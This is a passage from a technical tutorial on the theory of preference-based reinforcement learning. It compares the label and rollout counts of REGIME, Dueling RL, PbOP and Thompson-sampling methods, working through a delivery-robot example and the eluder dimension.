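Jin and colleagues prove that about $H^5S^2A/\epsilon^2$ episodes are enough to find policies within $\epsilon$ of the best for any number of rewards, and that every method needs at least about $H^2S^2A/\epsilon^2$. With a single reward known in advance, the corresponding figure is $H^2SA/\epsilon^2$. Not knowing the reward therefore adds a factor of $S$, because the agent has to learn the whole distribution over next states, any of which might turn out to be valuable.

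### REGIME step by step

1. **Learn the transitions.** Call the oracle to obtain $\hat P$, which gives an estimate $\hat\phi(\pi)$ of the expected features of any policy.
2. **Start the design matrix** at $V_1 = \lambda I$.
3. **Choose the least covered pair of policies.** In round $n$, find the two policies that maximize $\|\hat\phi(\pi^0) - \hat\phi(\pi^1)\|_{V_n^{-1}}$.
4. **Update the design matrix.** Write $x_n$ for the selected difference and set $V_{n+1} = V_n + x_nx_n^\top$. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are $N$ pairs of policies.
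5. **Run the pairs.** Execute both policies of each pair once in the real environment and store the two trajectories.
6. **Ask for labels.** Send all $N$ trajectory pairs to the labelers at once.
7. **Fit the reward** by maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model, with a cap on the length of the weights.
8. **Plan.** Return the policy that maximizes $\langle\hat\phi(\pi), \hat\theta\rangle$.

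Steps 3 and 4 only require computation with the learned model, so the robot doesn't move and nobody has to watch it. People are needed only in step 6, so they can work in parallel, and engineers can retune everything else without calling them back. Step 8 can use any efficient reinforcement learning algorithm to optimize the fitted reward, and it doesn't have to use the same $\hat P$.

### Three rounds with the delivery robot

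Suppose the robot has learned that the bench is occupied half the time, and it considers four policies. It can cross the lawn, take the path and squeeze past people, take the path and wait for them to move, or stay at the depot. Their expected features are $(1,3,0)$, $(1,0,0.5)$, $(0.5,0,0)$ and $(0,0,0)$. The table shows the squared norm of each pair in the first three rounds, with $\lambda = 1$. REGIME selects the pair in bold.

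| Policies | Expected difference | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn and stay | (1, 3, 0) | **10.00** | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Lawn and squeeze | (0, 3, −0.5) | 9.25 | **1.89** | 0.65 |
| Lawn and wait | (0.5, 3, 0) | 9.25 | 1.05 | 0.52 |
| Squeeze and stay | (1, 0, 0.5) | 1.25 | 1.16 | **0.76** |
| Squeeze and wait | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Wait and stay | (0.5, 0, 0) | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

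Crossing the lawn and staying at the depot differ the most, so REGIME selects them first. The next two pairs in the table were tied in round 1, but $(0.5, 3, 0)$ points in nearly the same direction as the first query, so its norm falls further. Comparing the lawn with squeezing past is therefore more informative in round 2. By round 3, the earlier queries cover the grass direction well enough that a pair without any grass has the largest norm. In round 4, the rule would return to the lawn and the depot.

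Two of the three selected pairs include a robot that never leaves the depot, which no owner would want. A person's first few answers could have shown this, and the remaining labels could then have been used to compare the policies still in contention. REGIME can't adapt in this way because it chooses every pair before seeing any answer.

The choice of $\lambda$ also affects which pairs REGIME selects. The guarantee below requires $\lambda = 20$ for this robot. With that value, a single comparison barely changes the design matrix, so REGIME would select the pair of lawn and depot twice before moving on to the pair of lawn and squeezing past.

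When the robot runs the pair from round 2, it either finds the bench empty, which gives $x = (0,3,0)$, or squeezes past somebody, which gives $x = (0,3,-1)$. The labeler sees one of these outcomes, but REGIME planned for their average, which includes half a close pass. Its guarantee has to allow for the difference between that average and what the labeler sees.

### How many labels the guarantee requires

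Zhan and colleagues let the reward weights differ from step to step. Each step has $d$ known features, with a feature vector of length at most $R$ and a weight vector of length at most $B$. Their Theorem 1 states that REGIME returns a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best one in the class, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

$$\lambda \ge 4HR^2, \qquad N \ge \tilde O\!\left(\frac{\lambda\,\kappa^2B^2R^2H^4d^2\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}\right), \qquad \epsilon' \le \frac{\epsilon}{6BR\sqrt{H^5d\log N}}.$$

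The notation $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The regularization constant $\lambda$ appears inside the bound on $N$, so its own minimum adds another factor of $HR^2$. With the smallest allowed $\lambda$, the label count is

$$N = \tilde O\!\left(\frac{\kappa^2B^2R^4H^5d^2\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}\right).$$

Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of labels needed, as does doubling the number of features. Doubling the episode length multiplies it by 32, even if $\kappa$ stays the same, which it often won't.

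These requirements are too demanding to meet in practice. For values like the delivery robot's, with $H = 5$, $d = 3$, $R = 1$, $B \approx 2.3$ and $\kappa \approx 9.5$, and an allowed error of 0.1, the formula gives about 1.3 billion labels, ignoring the hidden factors. The transition model would have to be accurate to about 0.000016, so the robot would need to walk past the bench more than a billion times. The theorem is still useful for showing which quantities the label count depends on.

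### Where the error comes from

The proof is easiest to follow if the agent knows the transitions. The returned policy $\hat\pi$ is the best one for the fitted reward, so it can fall short under the true reward only because the weights are wrong:

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi) \le \langle\phi(\pi^*) - \phi(\hat\pi),\ \theta^* - \hat\theta\rangle \le \|\phi(\pi^*) - \phi(\hat\pi)\|_{V^{-1}}\cdot\|\theta^* - \hat\theta\|_V.$$

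Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $V$ is the final design matrix. The first factor measures how well the queries cover the one comparison that matters, between the best policy and the returned one. Nobody knows in advance which comparison that is. But REGIME selected the least covered pair in every round, so this pair's norm was never larger than the selected one. The elliptical potential argument then bounds it by

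$$\sqrt{\frac{2Hd\log\big(1 + N/(Hd)\big)}{N}}.$$

The dimension is $Hd$ because each of the $H$ steps has its own $d$ weights. The argument needs the condition on $\lambda$ because a feature difference can have squared length up to $4HR^2$, and a $\lambda$ at least that large keeps every squared norm below 1.

The second factor contains three errors.

**Reward fit.** Labelers' answers are partly random, so the fitted weights have some error. Zhu and colleagues' analysis of logistic regression bounds this error by a constant times $\sqrt{\kappa^2(Hd + \log(1/\delta)) + \lambda HB^2}$. This bound doesn't grow with $N$, and the coverage factor shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, so their product goes to zero as $N$ grows.

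**Trajectories that differ from their expectation.** The bound on the reward fit applies to a design matrix built from the trajectories the labelers saw, but REGIME built its matrix from expected features. Switching from the observed matrix to the expected one at most doubles the squared error and adds a term of order $H^3dR^2B^2\log(N/\delta)$. On average the randomness helps, because the mean of $xx^\top$ equals the outer product of the mean of $x$ with itself plus a covariance matrix. In the robot's comparison of the lawn with squeezing past, the entry for close passes is 0.5 on average instead of the planned 0.25. The extra term covers an unlucky run in which too few trips met anyone at the bench.

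If the estimated transition model $\hat P$ is off by $\epsilon'$ at each step, the errors in the predicted state distribution can add up to $h\epsilon'$ by step $h$. Over an episode, this changes the relevant reward differences by at most $BRH^2\epsilon'$. The theorem requires such a small $\epsilon'$ because the error affects the choice of pairs, the design matrix and the final planning step.

The proof supports a better bound than the one in the theorem. The three terms in the second factor add up, but the last step of the proof bounds their sum by a product, which multiplies $\kappa^2$ by $\lambda B^2R^2$. Keeping the sum gives a label count of order

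$$\frac{\kappa^2H^2d^2 + B^2R^2H^4d^2}{\epsilon^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors. For the robot, this is about 5 million instead of 1.3 billion. That's still far too many, but it suggests that the high powers of $H$ and $R$ come partly from the bookkeeping.

### Earlier methods

Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave what they believe was the first regret guarantee for preference-based reinforcement learning. Their agent maintains a probability distribution over possible transitions and rewards. In each round it draws two samples from this distribution, runs the best policy for each, asks which trajectory was better, and updates the distribution. The expected regret after $T$ steps is asymptotically of order $S\sqrt{2AT\log A}$, so the guarantee doesn't give the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy.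 The guarantee also assumes that the probability of a preference is linear in the reward difference.

Novoseller and colleagues had no reason to separate rollouts from labels, because they assume that running an experiment takes as many resources as asking about it. They give robots that interact with people as an example.

*Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) counts environment steps and comparisons separately. Its method works backward from the last step of the episode. For each state, the agent learns to reach it using an artificial reward, as in the exploration method of Jin and colleagues. Once there, the agent tries one of two actions and then follows the best policy found so far. After it has tried both, a labeler compares the two continuations, and a dueling bandit algorithm decides which actions to try next. The labeler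 never has to judge trajectories that failed to reach the state.

In simulations on a small grid and on random problems with 20 states, this method found better policies than Novoseller and colleagues' method with the same number of episodes. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the older method aims for low regret rather than a good final policy.

The bound of Xu and colleagues assumes that labelers prefer the better policy in more than half of comparisons, by a margin at least proportional to the difference in value. This is a strong assumption, and they give an example in which it fails. One policy earns 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, while another always earns 0.01. The first has ten times the value, but a labeler who never errs will prefer the second nine times out of ten. REGIME doesn't need this assumption because it fits a reward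 to trajectories and compares policies only afterward.

Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, brought in the linear reward model. Their algorithm repeats the following loop:

1. Fit the weights to all the answers so far.
2. Keep the policies that might still be the best, given the uncertainty about the weights and the transitions.
3. Among these, select the pair that is the most uncertain.
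4. Run both policies, ask for one label, and update the estimates.

The measure of uncertainty in step 3 includes a bonus for state–action pairs that the agent has rarely tried, so the same rounds also serve to learn the transitions. The regret is at most of order

$$\kappa d\sqrt T + H^{3/2}\sqrt{SAdTH} + HS\sqrt{AdTH}.$$

Dividing by $T$ gives the average loss per round. Setting that average to $\epsilon$, solving for $T$, and leaving out $H$ gives $(S^2Ad + \kappa^2d^2)/\epsilon^2$ rounds. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, extended the approach beyond finite state spaces and linear rewards, also with one label per episode.

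Pacchiano and colleagues' agent discards policies in step 2 as answers come in, so it would soon stop comparing anything with a robot that stays at the depot. This makes their method more attractive if bad trajectories do real harm during learning, but the labeler has to wait for new rollouts in every round.

### Why the number of states drops out

The table leaves out $B$, $R$, $H$, logarithmic factors and, for Xu and colleagues, the constant in their assumption about labelers.

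| Method | Rollouts | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, fewer labels | $S^2A/\epsilon^3$ | $SA/\epsilon^2$ |
| Xu and colleagues, fewer rollouts | $S^2A/\epsilon^2$ | $S^2A/\epsilon^2$ |
| Pacchiano and colleagues | $(S^2Ad + \kappa^2d^2)/\epsilon^2$ | $(S^2Ad + \kappa^2d^2)/\epsilon^2$ |
| REGIME | $(S^2Ad + \kappa^2d^2)/\epsilon^2$ | $\kappa^2d^2/\epsilon^2$ |

REGIME needs as many rollouts as the method of Pacchiano and colleagues. The term $S^2Ad$ comes from learning the transitions. Its $S^2A$ factor is from Jin and colleagues' bound, and the extra $d$ comes from the model accuracy that Theorem 1 requires. The term $\kappa^2d^2$ comes from learning the weights.

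Only the reward weights have to be learned from people, since a label gives no information about where an action leads. Pacchiano and colleagues nevertheless collect a label in every round, including the many rounds that mainly serve to learn the transitions. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, 10 features and $\kappa = 10$, the transition term is 100 million and the reward term is 10,000, each divided by $\epsilon^2$. By these bounds, REGIME reduces the label count by a factor of about 10,000, though both are upper bounds and the true gap could be smaller.

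Besides the separation, this requires a reward that depends on few features. If every state–action pair has its own reward, then $d = SA$, and REGIME's label count becomes $\kappa^2S^2A^2/\epsilon^2$. In the example, that is 10 billion$/\epsilon^2$ instead of 10,000$/\epsilon^2$. The method of Xu and colleagues looks much better in this case, because its label count grows only in proportion to $SA$. They also cite a lower bound of the same order on labels, so without compact features the label count must depend on the number of states.

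### Reusing the trajectories

REGIME's choice of pairs doesn't depend on the reward, so people with different tastes can label the same trajectories. Suppose twenty households each want a robot tuned to their own preferences. The robot can explore the neighborhood once and record one set of trajectory pairs for every household to label. With the method of Pacchiano and colleagues, it would have to explore again for each household, because its exploration policies depend on earlier answers. Reuse cuts the number of rollouts by a factor of twenty but doesn't reduce the number of labels. Requiring all twenty policies to be good at once only changes $\log(1/\delta)$ to $\log(20/\delta)$.

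*Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) bounds the number of episodes needed to explore for many rewards at once. About $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$ episodes are enough if the number of rewards is at most polynomial in $S$, $A$ and $H$, and if the rewards are fixed independently of the exploration data. No method could use substantially fewer even for one reward known in advance, so the additional rewards require almost no extra episodes. For arbitrarily many rewards, including ones that an adversary picks after seeing the data, the number of episodes rises to $H^3S^2A/\epsilon^2$.

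REGIME doesn't obviously qualify for the lower rate. Its fitted reward depends on the exploration data, because the learned model determines which pairs the robot runs and therefore which questions people answer. It also needs accurate features for every policy, not just one good policy per reward. But even the higher rate of Li and colleagues is a factor of $H^2$ smaller than the $H^5S^2A/\epsilon^2$ of Jin and colleagues.

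### Linear MDPs

A rollout count that grows with $S^2$ is useless if the state is a camera image. Zhan and colleagues therefore give a second algorithm, REGIME-lin, for linear MDPs. In these, both the reward and the transition probabilities are linear in the known features $\phi_h(s,a)$:

$$r_h(s,a) = \phi_h(s,a)^\top\theta_h, \qquad P_h(s'\mid s,a) = \phi_h(s,a)^\top\mu_h(s').$$

The $\mu_h$ are unknown and can differ for every next state, so learning the full transition model could still require a number of rollouts that depends on $S$. REGIME uses $\hat P$ only to estimate $\phi(\pi)$, so REGIME-lin avoids learning the transition model and estimates $\phi(\pi)$ more directly.

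The agent first collects $K$ exploratory trajectories. It keeps a matrix $\Lambda_h$ for each step, which is like the design matrix but sums the outer products of the features themselves instead of feature differences. The agent then pays itself a bonus for visiting poorly covered states and actions,

$$b_h(s,a) = \min\big\{\beta\,\|\phi_h(s,a)\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}},\ H-h+1\big\},$$

and uses $b_h/H$ as its reward. After each episode it updates the matrices, plans again, and goes wherever the bonus is now large. The method comes from Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*.

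The agent then estimates the expected features by policy evaluation. For example, to estimate how often a policy passes close to people at step 3, the agent defines a reward of one point for each close pass at step 3 and zero for everything else. The policy's value under this reward equals the expected feature, and the agent can estimate it by least squares from the stored trajectories, working backward from the last step. Repeating this for each of the $d$ features at each of the $H$ steps gives the whole vector $\hat\phi(\pi)$. REGIME-lin then chooses pairs, runs them and collects labels in the same way as REGIME.

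The label count is the same as before. The number of exploratory trajectories is

$$K = \tilde O\!\left(\frac{H^9B^2R^4d^5\log(\mathcal N_\Pi/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}\right),$$

where $\mathcal N_\Pi$ is the number of policies needed to approximate every policy in the class closely. For policies that choose actions by a softmax over linear scores, $\log\mathcal N_\Pi$ is roughly proportional to $d$. Leaving out $B$, $R$ and $H$, the algorithm needs $(d^6 + \kappa^2d^2)/\epsilon^2$ rollouts and $\kappa^2d^2/\epsilon^2$ labels, and it returns a policy within $2\epsilon$ of the best policy of any kind. Neither count depends on the number of states.

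With ten features and $\kappa = 10$, this is about a hundred rollouts per label. But the sixth power of $d$ grows quickly. According to *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020), the exploration method of Wang and colleagues needs only on the order of $d^3H^6/\epsilon^2$ episodes for its original purpose, finding a good policy once someone supplies a reward. REGIME-lin needs more partly because it has to estimate every policy's features accurately enough to compare any two policies.

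### What has to be true

The guarantees require that the designer know the right features and that the reward at each step be a weighted sum of them. Pacchiano and colleagues allow more, since their features can describe a whole trajectory. Their model can directly represent an owner who cares whether the robot touches the grass at all, but not for how long. To represent the same preference in REGIME, the designer would have to add to the state a record of whether the robot has already touched the grass.

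The reward-free oracle's error has to be small for every policy in the class at once. Zhan and colleagues call this requirement mild because the error only has to be small on average over the states that each policy visits. They point to existing oracles for finite state spaces and for low-rank MDPs, where the transitions have a linear structure but the agent doesn't have to know the features in advance. An environment with neither structure has no such guarantee, although the designer can still use a learned simulator and hope it is accurate enough.

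REGIME also has to find the exact best pair of policies in every round. The robot example had only six pairs to check, but with $S$ states there are up to $A^{SH}$ deterministic policies. The proof assumes that the algorithm maximizes over all pairs of them. Zhan and colleagues don't explain how to do this efficiently, and Schlaginhaufen and colleagues later used randomized exploration to keep the computation tractable.

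## Linear and general reward models

REGIME's label count doesn't depend on the number of states because the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. People's preferences may not fit that form. An owner might not mind one step on the grass but be furious about two, and no single weight on grass steps can express that. A designer who expects such preferences can allow a richer set of reward functions, but then most of the formulas used so far no longer apply.

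### What linearity buys

With a linear reward, the design matrix records everything the learner needs from its past queries. With ten features, it has 55 distinct entries, whether the learner has made 100 queries or a million. The uncertainty about a new pair is a multiple of $\|x\|_{V^{-1}}$, which takes about $d^2$ multiplications to compute.

Linearity also simplifies the comparison of policies. The value of a policy is $\langle\theta^*, \phi(\pi)\rangle$, so REGIME needs only the policy's average features. Suppose instead that the owner forgives one close pass per trip but not two. A policy that makes one close pass on every trip and a policy that makes two on half of its trips have the same average number of close passes, but the owner much prefers the first. To compare them, the agent has to know the distribution of trajectories under each policy.

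### A set of functions instead of an ellipsoid

Suppose the designer knows only that the true function belongs to some class $\mathcal F$. Each function $f$ in the class assigns a number to every pair of trajectories $z$, which can be a reward difference or a preference probability. The learner finds the function $\hat f$ that best fits the answers so far and keeps all the functions that make similar predictions on the past pairs:

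$$\mathcal F_n = \Big\{f\in\mathcal F : \sum_{i=1}^n \big(f(z_i)-\hat f(z_i)\big)^2 \le \beta\Big\}.$$

This is the confidence set. Its width at a new pair is the largest disagreement between any two of its members:

$$w_n(z) = \max_{f,f'\in\mathcal F_n} \big(f(z)-f'(z)\big).$$

In the linear case, the confidence set is the ellipsoid from before, apart from the small term $\lambda I$, and the width works out to $2\sqrt\beta\,\|x\|_{V^{-1}}$. Each part of the linear theory has a counterpart:

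| Linear reward | General class |
|---|---|
| Design matrix | Full list of past pairs |
| Ellipsoid of plausible weights | Set of functions that fit the answers |
| Norm $\|x\|_{V^{-1}}$ | Width of the set at the pair |
| Number of features, in the size of the ellipsoid | Logarithm of the covering number |
| Number of features, in the elliptical potential argument | Eluder dimension |

The radius $\beta$ must be large enough to keep the true function in the set despite noise in the answers. Each wrong function has some chance of fitting the noisy answers better than the true function does. Guarding against $N$ functions at once adds a term proportional to $\log N$ to the radius. For an infinite class, the covering number replaces $N$. It is the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class is within $\epsilon$ of one of them at every pair. For a linear class, the logarithm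 of the covering number is about $d\log(1/\epsilon)$.

The radius grows only logarithmically with the size of the function class. In *Human-in-the-loop*, Chen and colleagues use the radius $8\log(2K\mathcal N/\delta)$ for $K$ episodes and covering number $\mathcal N$. With 10,000 episodes and $\delta = 0.05$, the radius is about 158 for a thousand candidate functions and 214 for a million.

### The eluder dimension

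A small covering number doesn't guarantee that the learner will find the right function quickly. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013) gives an extreme example in which every action is a number between 0 and 1, and only one, chosen uniformly at random, earns a reward. Each failure rules out only one number, so every algorithm's expected loss in each round is the full reward.

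Russo and Van Roy introduced the eluder dimension to describe this difficulty. A pair $z$ is $\alpha$-independent of earlier pairs $z_1,\dots,z_n$ if some two functions $f, f'$ in the class satisfy

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n \big(f(z_i)-f'(z_i)\big)^2}\le\alpha \qquad\text{and}\qquad |f(z)-f'(z)|>\alpha.$$

In other words, the functions nearly agree on every pair asked about so far but differ on $z$. The $\alpha$-eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some $\alpha'\ge\alpha$, every pair is $\alpha'$-independent of the pairs before it.

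**A tiny finite class.** Suppose the yard has three flower beds, and the owner cares about at most one of them. A labeler compares a route that crosses one bed with a route that avoids all three. The table gives the chance that the labeler prefers the route that avoids the beds.

| Candidate function | Query about bed 1 | Query about bed 2 | Query about bed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bed matters | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
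| Bed 1 matters | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bed 2 matters | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Bed 3 matters | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

At $\alpha = 0.3$, bed 1 is independent of the empty list because the first two functions differ there by 0.4. Bed 2 is independent of bed 1 because "no bed matters" and "bed 2 matters" agree on bed 1 and differ on bed 2. Bed 3 is independent of both for the same reason. Any two functions that agree to within 0.3 on all three queries are identical, so the sequence ends and the eluder dimension is 3. With 1,000 beds, the eluder dimension would be 1,000, but the logarithm of the number of functions would be only 6.9.

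**A linear class.** If the answers were exact, two weight vectors that agreed on some feature differences would agree on all combinations of them. A new query could then be a surprise only if it were linearly independent of the earlier ones, which can happen at most $d$ times. The tolerance $\alpha$ adds a logarithm. Let $u$ be the difference between two weight vectors of length at most $B$, and let all feature differences have length at most $L$. If $x$ is $\alpha$-independent of the earlier queries, some $u$ satisfies $\sum_i\langle u,x_i\rangle^2\le\alpha^2$ and $|\langle u,x\rangle|>\alpha$. Setting $\lambda=\alpha^2/4B^2$ in the design matrix gives $\|u\|_V^2\le 2\alpha^2$, so

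$$\alpha < |\langle u,x\rangle| \le \|u\|_V\,\|x\|_{V^{-1}} \le \sqrt2\,\alpha\,\|x\|_{V^{-1}}.$$

The squared norm of $x$ therefore exceeds 1/2, and each surprise multiplies the determinant of the design matrix by more than 1.5. The elliptical potential argument limits how large the determinant can become, so the length $m$ of the sequence satisfies

$$m \le \frac{d}{\log 1.5}\,\log\Big(1+\frac{4mB^2L^2}{d\,\alpha^2}\Big).$$

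With $d=10$, $BL=1$ and $\alpha=0.1$, there can be at most 224 surprises. At $\alpha=0.01$ the limit rises only to about 350. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) reports a matching lower bound of order $d\log(BL/\alpha)$.

The eluder dimension counts surprises along the worst possible sequence of questions, which can be much longer than a well-chosen one. Suppose the owner objects to every speed above some limit, and the robot has 1,000 speeds. A robot that asks about the speeds from slowest to fastest may be unsure about every one. Li and colleagues show that the eluder dimension of such a class is the number of speeds. But if the answers are noise-free, ten questions are enough, because each one can halve the range. Choosing the pair with the greatest width doesn't guarantee this more efficient order, since all undecided speeds have the same width.

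### From surprises to a number of queries

If the width at a new pair exceeds $\alpha$, two functions in the confidence set differ by more than $\alpha$ there. Both are close to $\hat f$ on the past pairs, so the squared differences between them on those pairs add up to at most $4\beta$. Any group of past pairs on which the new pair depends contributes more than $\alpha^2$ to that sum, so there are fewer than $4\beta/\alpha^2$ disjoint groups. Russo and Van Roy use a counting argument to show that the width can therefore exceed $\alpha$ at most $(4\beta/\alpha^2+1)$ times the eluder dimension. This means the widths over $K$ queries add up to at most roughly $\sqrt{\dim_E\,\beta K}$. In the linear case, both $\dim_E$ and $\beta$ are about $d$, which gives $d\sqrt K$.

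A designer can also use widths to choose queries before seeing any answers. In *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, Kong and Yang (2023) measure the width at a new point as the largest disagreement there between any two functions in the class that nearly agree on the points already selected. This width doesn't depend on the answers. Their algorithm applies the greedy rule to a general class by repeatedly adding the point with the largest width, and it sends the whole batch to the labeler at the end.

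Kong and Yang ask labelers to judge single state–action pairs as good or bad, and assume that the chance of a "good" label always differs from one half by at least $\Delta$. Let $D$ be the larger of two measures of the class, one based on the eluder dimension and one on the covering number. The selected widths add up to about $D\sqrt N$ after $N$ queries and never increase, so the last one is at most about $D/\sqrt N$. Once this falls below $\Delta$, every point in the pool gets the right label. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that takes about $D^2/\Delta^2$ queries per step of the episode, or about 1,100 for $D = 10$ and labelers who are right 80% of the time.

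When the reward is either 0 or 1, the number of queries doesn't depend on how good the final policy has to be, because correct labels determine the reward exactly. This argument doesn't apply to a reward with continuous values. In a small simulation, Kong and Yang's method needed about 70 queries to get within 0.02 of the best policy, while passive selection needed about 200. The simulated reward was linear, so the experiment didn't test the general theory.

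### PbOP

Preference-based Optimistic Planning, or PbOP, is the algorithm in *Human-in-the-loop*. It learns the preference probability $\mathbb T(\tau^1,\tau^0)$ directly and doesn't assume that a reward exists. The two probabilities for a pair and its reverse must add up to one, and some policy $\pi^*$ must win at least half the time against every other policy. Cycles among the remaining policies are allowed. In each episode, PbOP follows the same loop as the algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues, but with general function classes for the preferences and the transitions:

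1. **Fit the preferences.** Choose the function in the class with the smallest squared error on the past answers.
2. **Fit the transitions.** Choose the transition model that best predicts the average of some function $V$ of the next state. Ordinary reinforcement learning would use an estimate of future reward as $V$. PbOP has no reward to work with, so it uses the $V$ on which the plausible models disagree most.
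3. **Build two confidence sets** around these fits, one for preferences and one for transitions.
4. **Compute the widths.** The preference bonus $b_{\mathbb T}(\tau^1,\tau^0)$ is the width of the first set at a pair of trajectories. The transition bonus $b_{\mathbb P}(\tau)$ adds up the widths of the second set along one trajectory.
5. **Discard policies that clearly lose.** Keep a policy only if, against every opponent, its estimated chance of winning plus all the bonuses is at least one half.
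6. **Choose the most uncertain pair** of the remaining policies, as measured by the expected sum of the bonuses.
7. **Run both policies once** and ask for one label.

In the delivery example, the lawn policy beats squeezing past in about 28% of comparisons, and staying at the depot beats squeezing past in about 19%. Suppose the fits are exact and the bonuses add up to 0.25 for either pair. Staying at the depot then has a win rate of at most 0.44 against squeezing past, which is below 0.5, so PbOP drops it. The lawn policy's upper limit is 0.53, so PbOP keeps it until the bonuses add up to less than 0.22.

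### The regret bound

For each policy it runs, PbOP incurs regret equal to $\pi^*$'s chance of beating that policy, minus one half. With high probability, the total over $K$ episodes is at most

$$\tilde O\Big(\sqrt{d_{\mathbb P}HK\log\mathcal N_{\mathbb P}} + \sqrt{d_{\mathbb T}K\log\mathcal N_{\mathbb T}}\Big),$$

where $d_{\mathbb P}$ and $d_{\mathbb T}$ are the eluder dimensions of the transition and preference classes, and $\mathcal N_{\mathbb P}$ and $\mathcal N_{\mathbb T}$ are their covering numbers. The number of states doesn't appear.

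When the transition probabilities are linear in $\tilde d_{\mathbb P}$ known features and the preference probabilities are linear in $\tilde d_{\mathbb T}$ known features, the bound becomes $\tilde d_{\mathbb P}\sqrt{HK}+\tilde d_{\mathbb T}\sqrt K$, up to logarithmic factors. Chen and colleagues also prove that every algorithm loses at least about $\tilde d_{\mathbb P}\sqrt K+\tilde d_{\mathbb T}\sqrt K$ on some problem of this kind. The two bounds match except for logarithmic factors and a factor of $\sqrt H$ on the transition term, and they suspect that the upper bound is loose.

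The lower bound comes from a problem in which the agent receives a score of 0 or 1 after each episode. The agent could run two episodes and report the higher-scoring one to a preference algorithm as preferred, flipping a coin for ties. Any good preference algorithm would therefore also solve the problem with scores, so it can't beat the known limits for that problem.

Measuring regret in preference probability changes what counts as a good policy. A policy with a rare large reward can have ten times the value of one with a small steady reward and still lose most comparisons to it, as in Xu and colleagues' example. PbOP would then favor the steady policy. This regret also doesn't distinguish between losing by 10 points and losing by 1,000, since both add about one half to it. A designer who cares about rare disasters should instead fit a reward and optimize its expected value.

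### Comparing more than two trajectories

Chen and colleagues extend PbOP to run $n$ policies per episode and observe all $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons between their trajectories. For a fixed number of rollouts, this divides the preference term of the regret by $\sqrt n$, up to constants, and leaves the transition term unchanged.

The gain comes from using more labels. Nine trajectories yield 36 comparisons when each is compared with every other, but only four or five when they are shown in pairs. Moving from $n=2$ to $n=9$ therefore takes eight times as many labels per rollout and reduces the preference term by a factor of $\sqrt{9/2}\approx2.1$. Eight times as many labels on fresh pairs would reduce the average preference loss by a factor of about 2.8. Comparing every pair makes sense when rollouts are harder to obtain than labels. It also requires a separate noisy answer for each of the 36 comparisons,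 and the analysis doesn't cover asking for a single ranking of all nine trajectories.

### What the logistic curve adds

The linear corollary assumes that the preference probability is linear in the features. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability is a logistic function of a linear function of the features, which makes the eluder dimension larger. Chen and colleagues bound it by about $d\,r^2$, up to logarithmic factors, where $r$ is the largest slope of the logistic function divided by the smallest.

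The factor of $r^2$ arises because two rewards can differ a lot and still predict nearly the same answers on the flat part of the curve, then predict very different answers for a pair on the steep part. A query can therefore be a surprise even if its squared norm is only about $1/(2r^2)$ instead of 1/2. Each surprise then increases the determinant by a much smaller factor, so about $r^2$ times as many surprises fit under the same limit.

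Under the Bradley–Terry model, $r=\kappa/4$ if some comparisons are nearly even. The value of $r^2$ is about 5.7 for reward differences of up to 2 and about 1,400 for differences of up to 5. The regret bound depends on the square root of the eluder dimension, so it grows in proportion to $r$.

Li and colleagues left open whether the factor $r^2$ was necessary. *Eluder dimension* (Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues, 2026) has since proved that the ordinary eluder dimension must grow at least somewhat with $\kappa$. For logistic models with weights of length up to $S$ and enough features, the lower bound contains the factor $e^{S/4300}$. This growth is exponential, but the factor stays close to 1 at realistic reward scales. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) shows, with its algorithm GINOP, that a local version of the eluder dimension can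 avoid the penalty in the main term of the regret.

### Thompson sampling and later results

PbOP has to search a set of functions for the largest disagreement. Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling, avoids this search by drawing a function at random from the posterior and acting on it. Novoseller and colleagues' agent also uses this method. Russo and Van Roy show that the expected regret of Thompson sampling, averaged over the prior, satisfies the bound for every valid choice of confidence sets. The sets appear only in the proof, so the algorithm doesn't have to compute them.

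*Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025) applies this idea to value functions, which give the expected future reward of each action in each state. In each round, the agent draws a value function from the posterior and follows the best policy under that function. A labeler compares the resulting trajectory with one from the previous round's policy. To compute how likely an answer is, the agent recovers each step's reward by subtracting the expected value of the next state from the value of the current action. Wu and Sun's PbTS instead samples rewards and transitions from a posterior.

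The regret, this time measured in reward, is of order $H\sqrt{dT\beta}$. Here $d$ is the Bellman eluder dimension, which applies the same counting to the errors a value function makes from one step to the next, and $\beta$ is proportional to $\kappa^2$ times the logarithm of a quantity similar to the covering number. For the logistic curve, Feng and Fu put $\kappa$ at 2. By their own definition it must be at least 4, and about 150 if total rewards can differ by 5, so the bound is much weaker than a value of 2 suggests.

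The result also requires strong assumptions. The designer must have the right prior, and the main analysis assumes the transitions are known, although Feng and Fu argue that estimating them adds only a smaller term. The class must also contain everything the posterior might produce. Feng and Fu note that enlarging a finite class to do so can make the logarithm of its size grow in proportion to $T$, in which case the regret bound also grows linearly and is vacuous.

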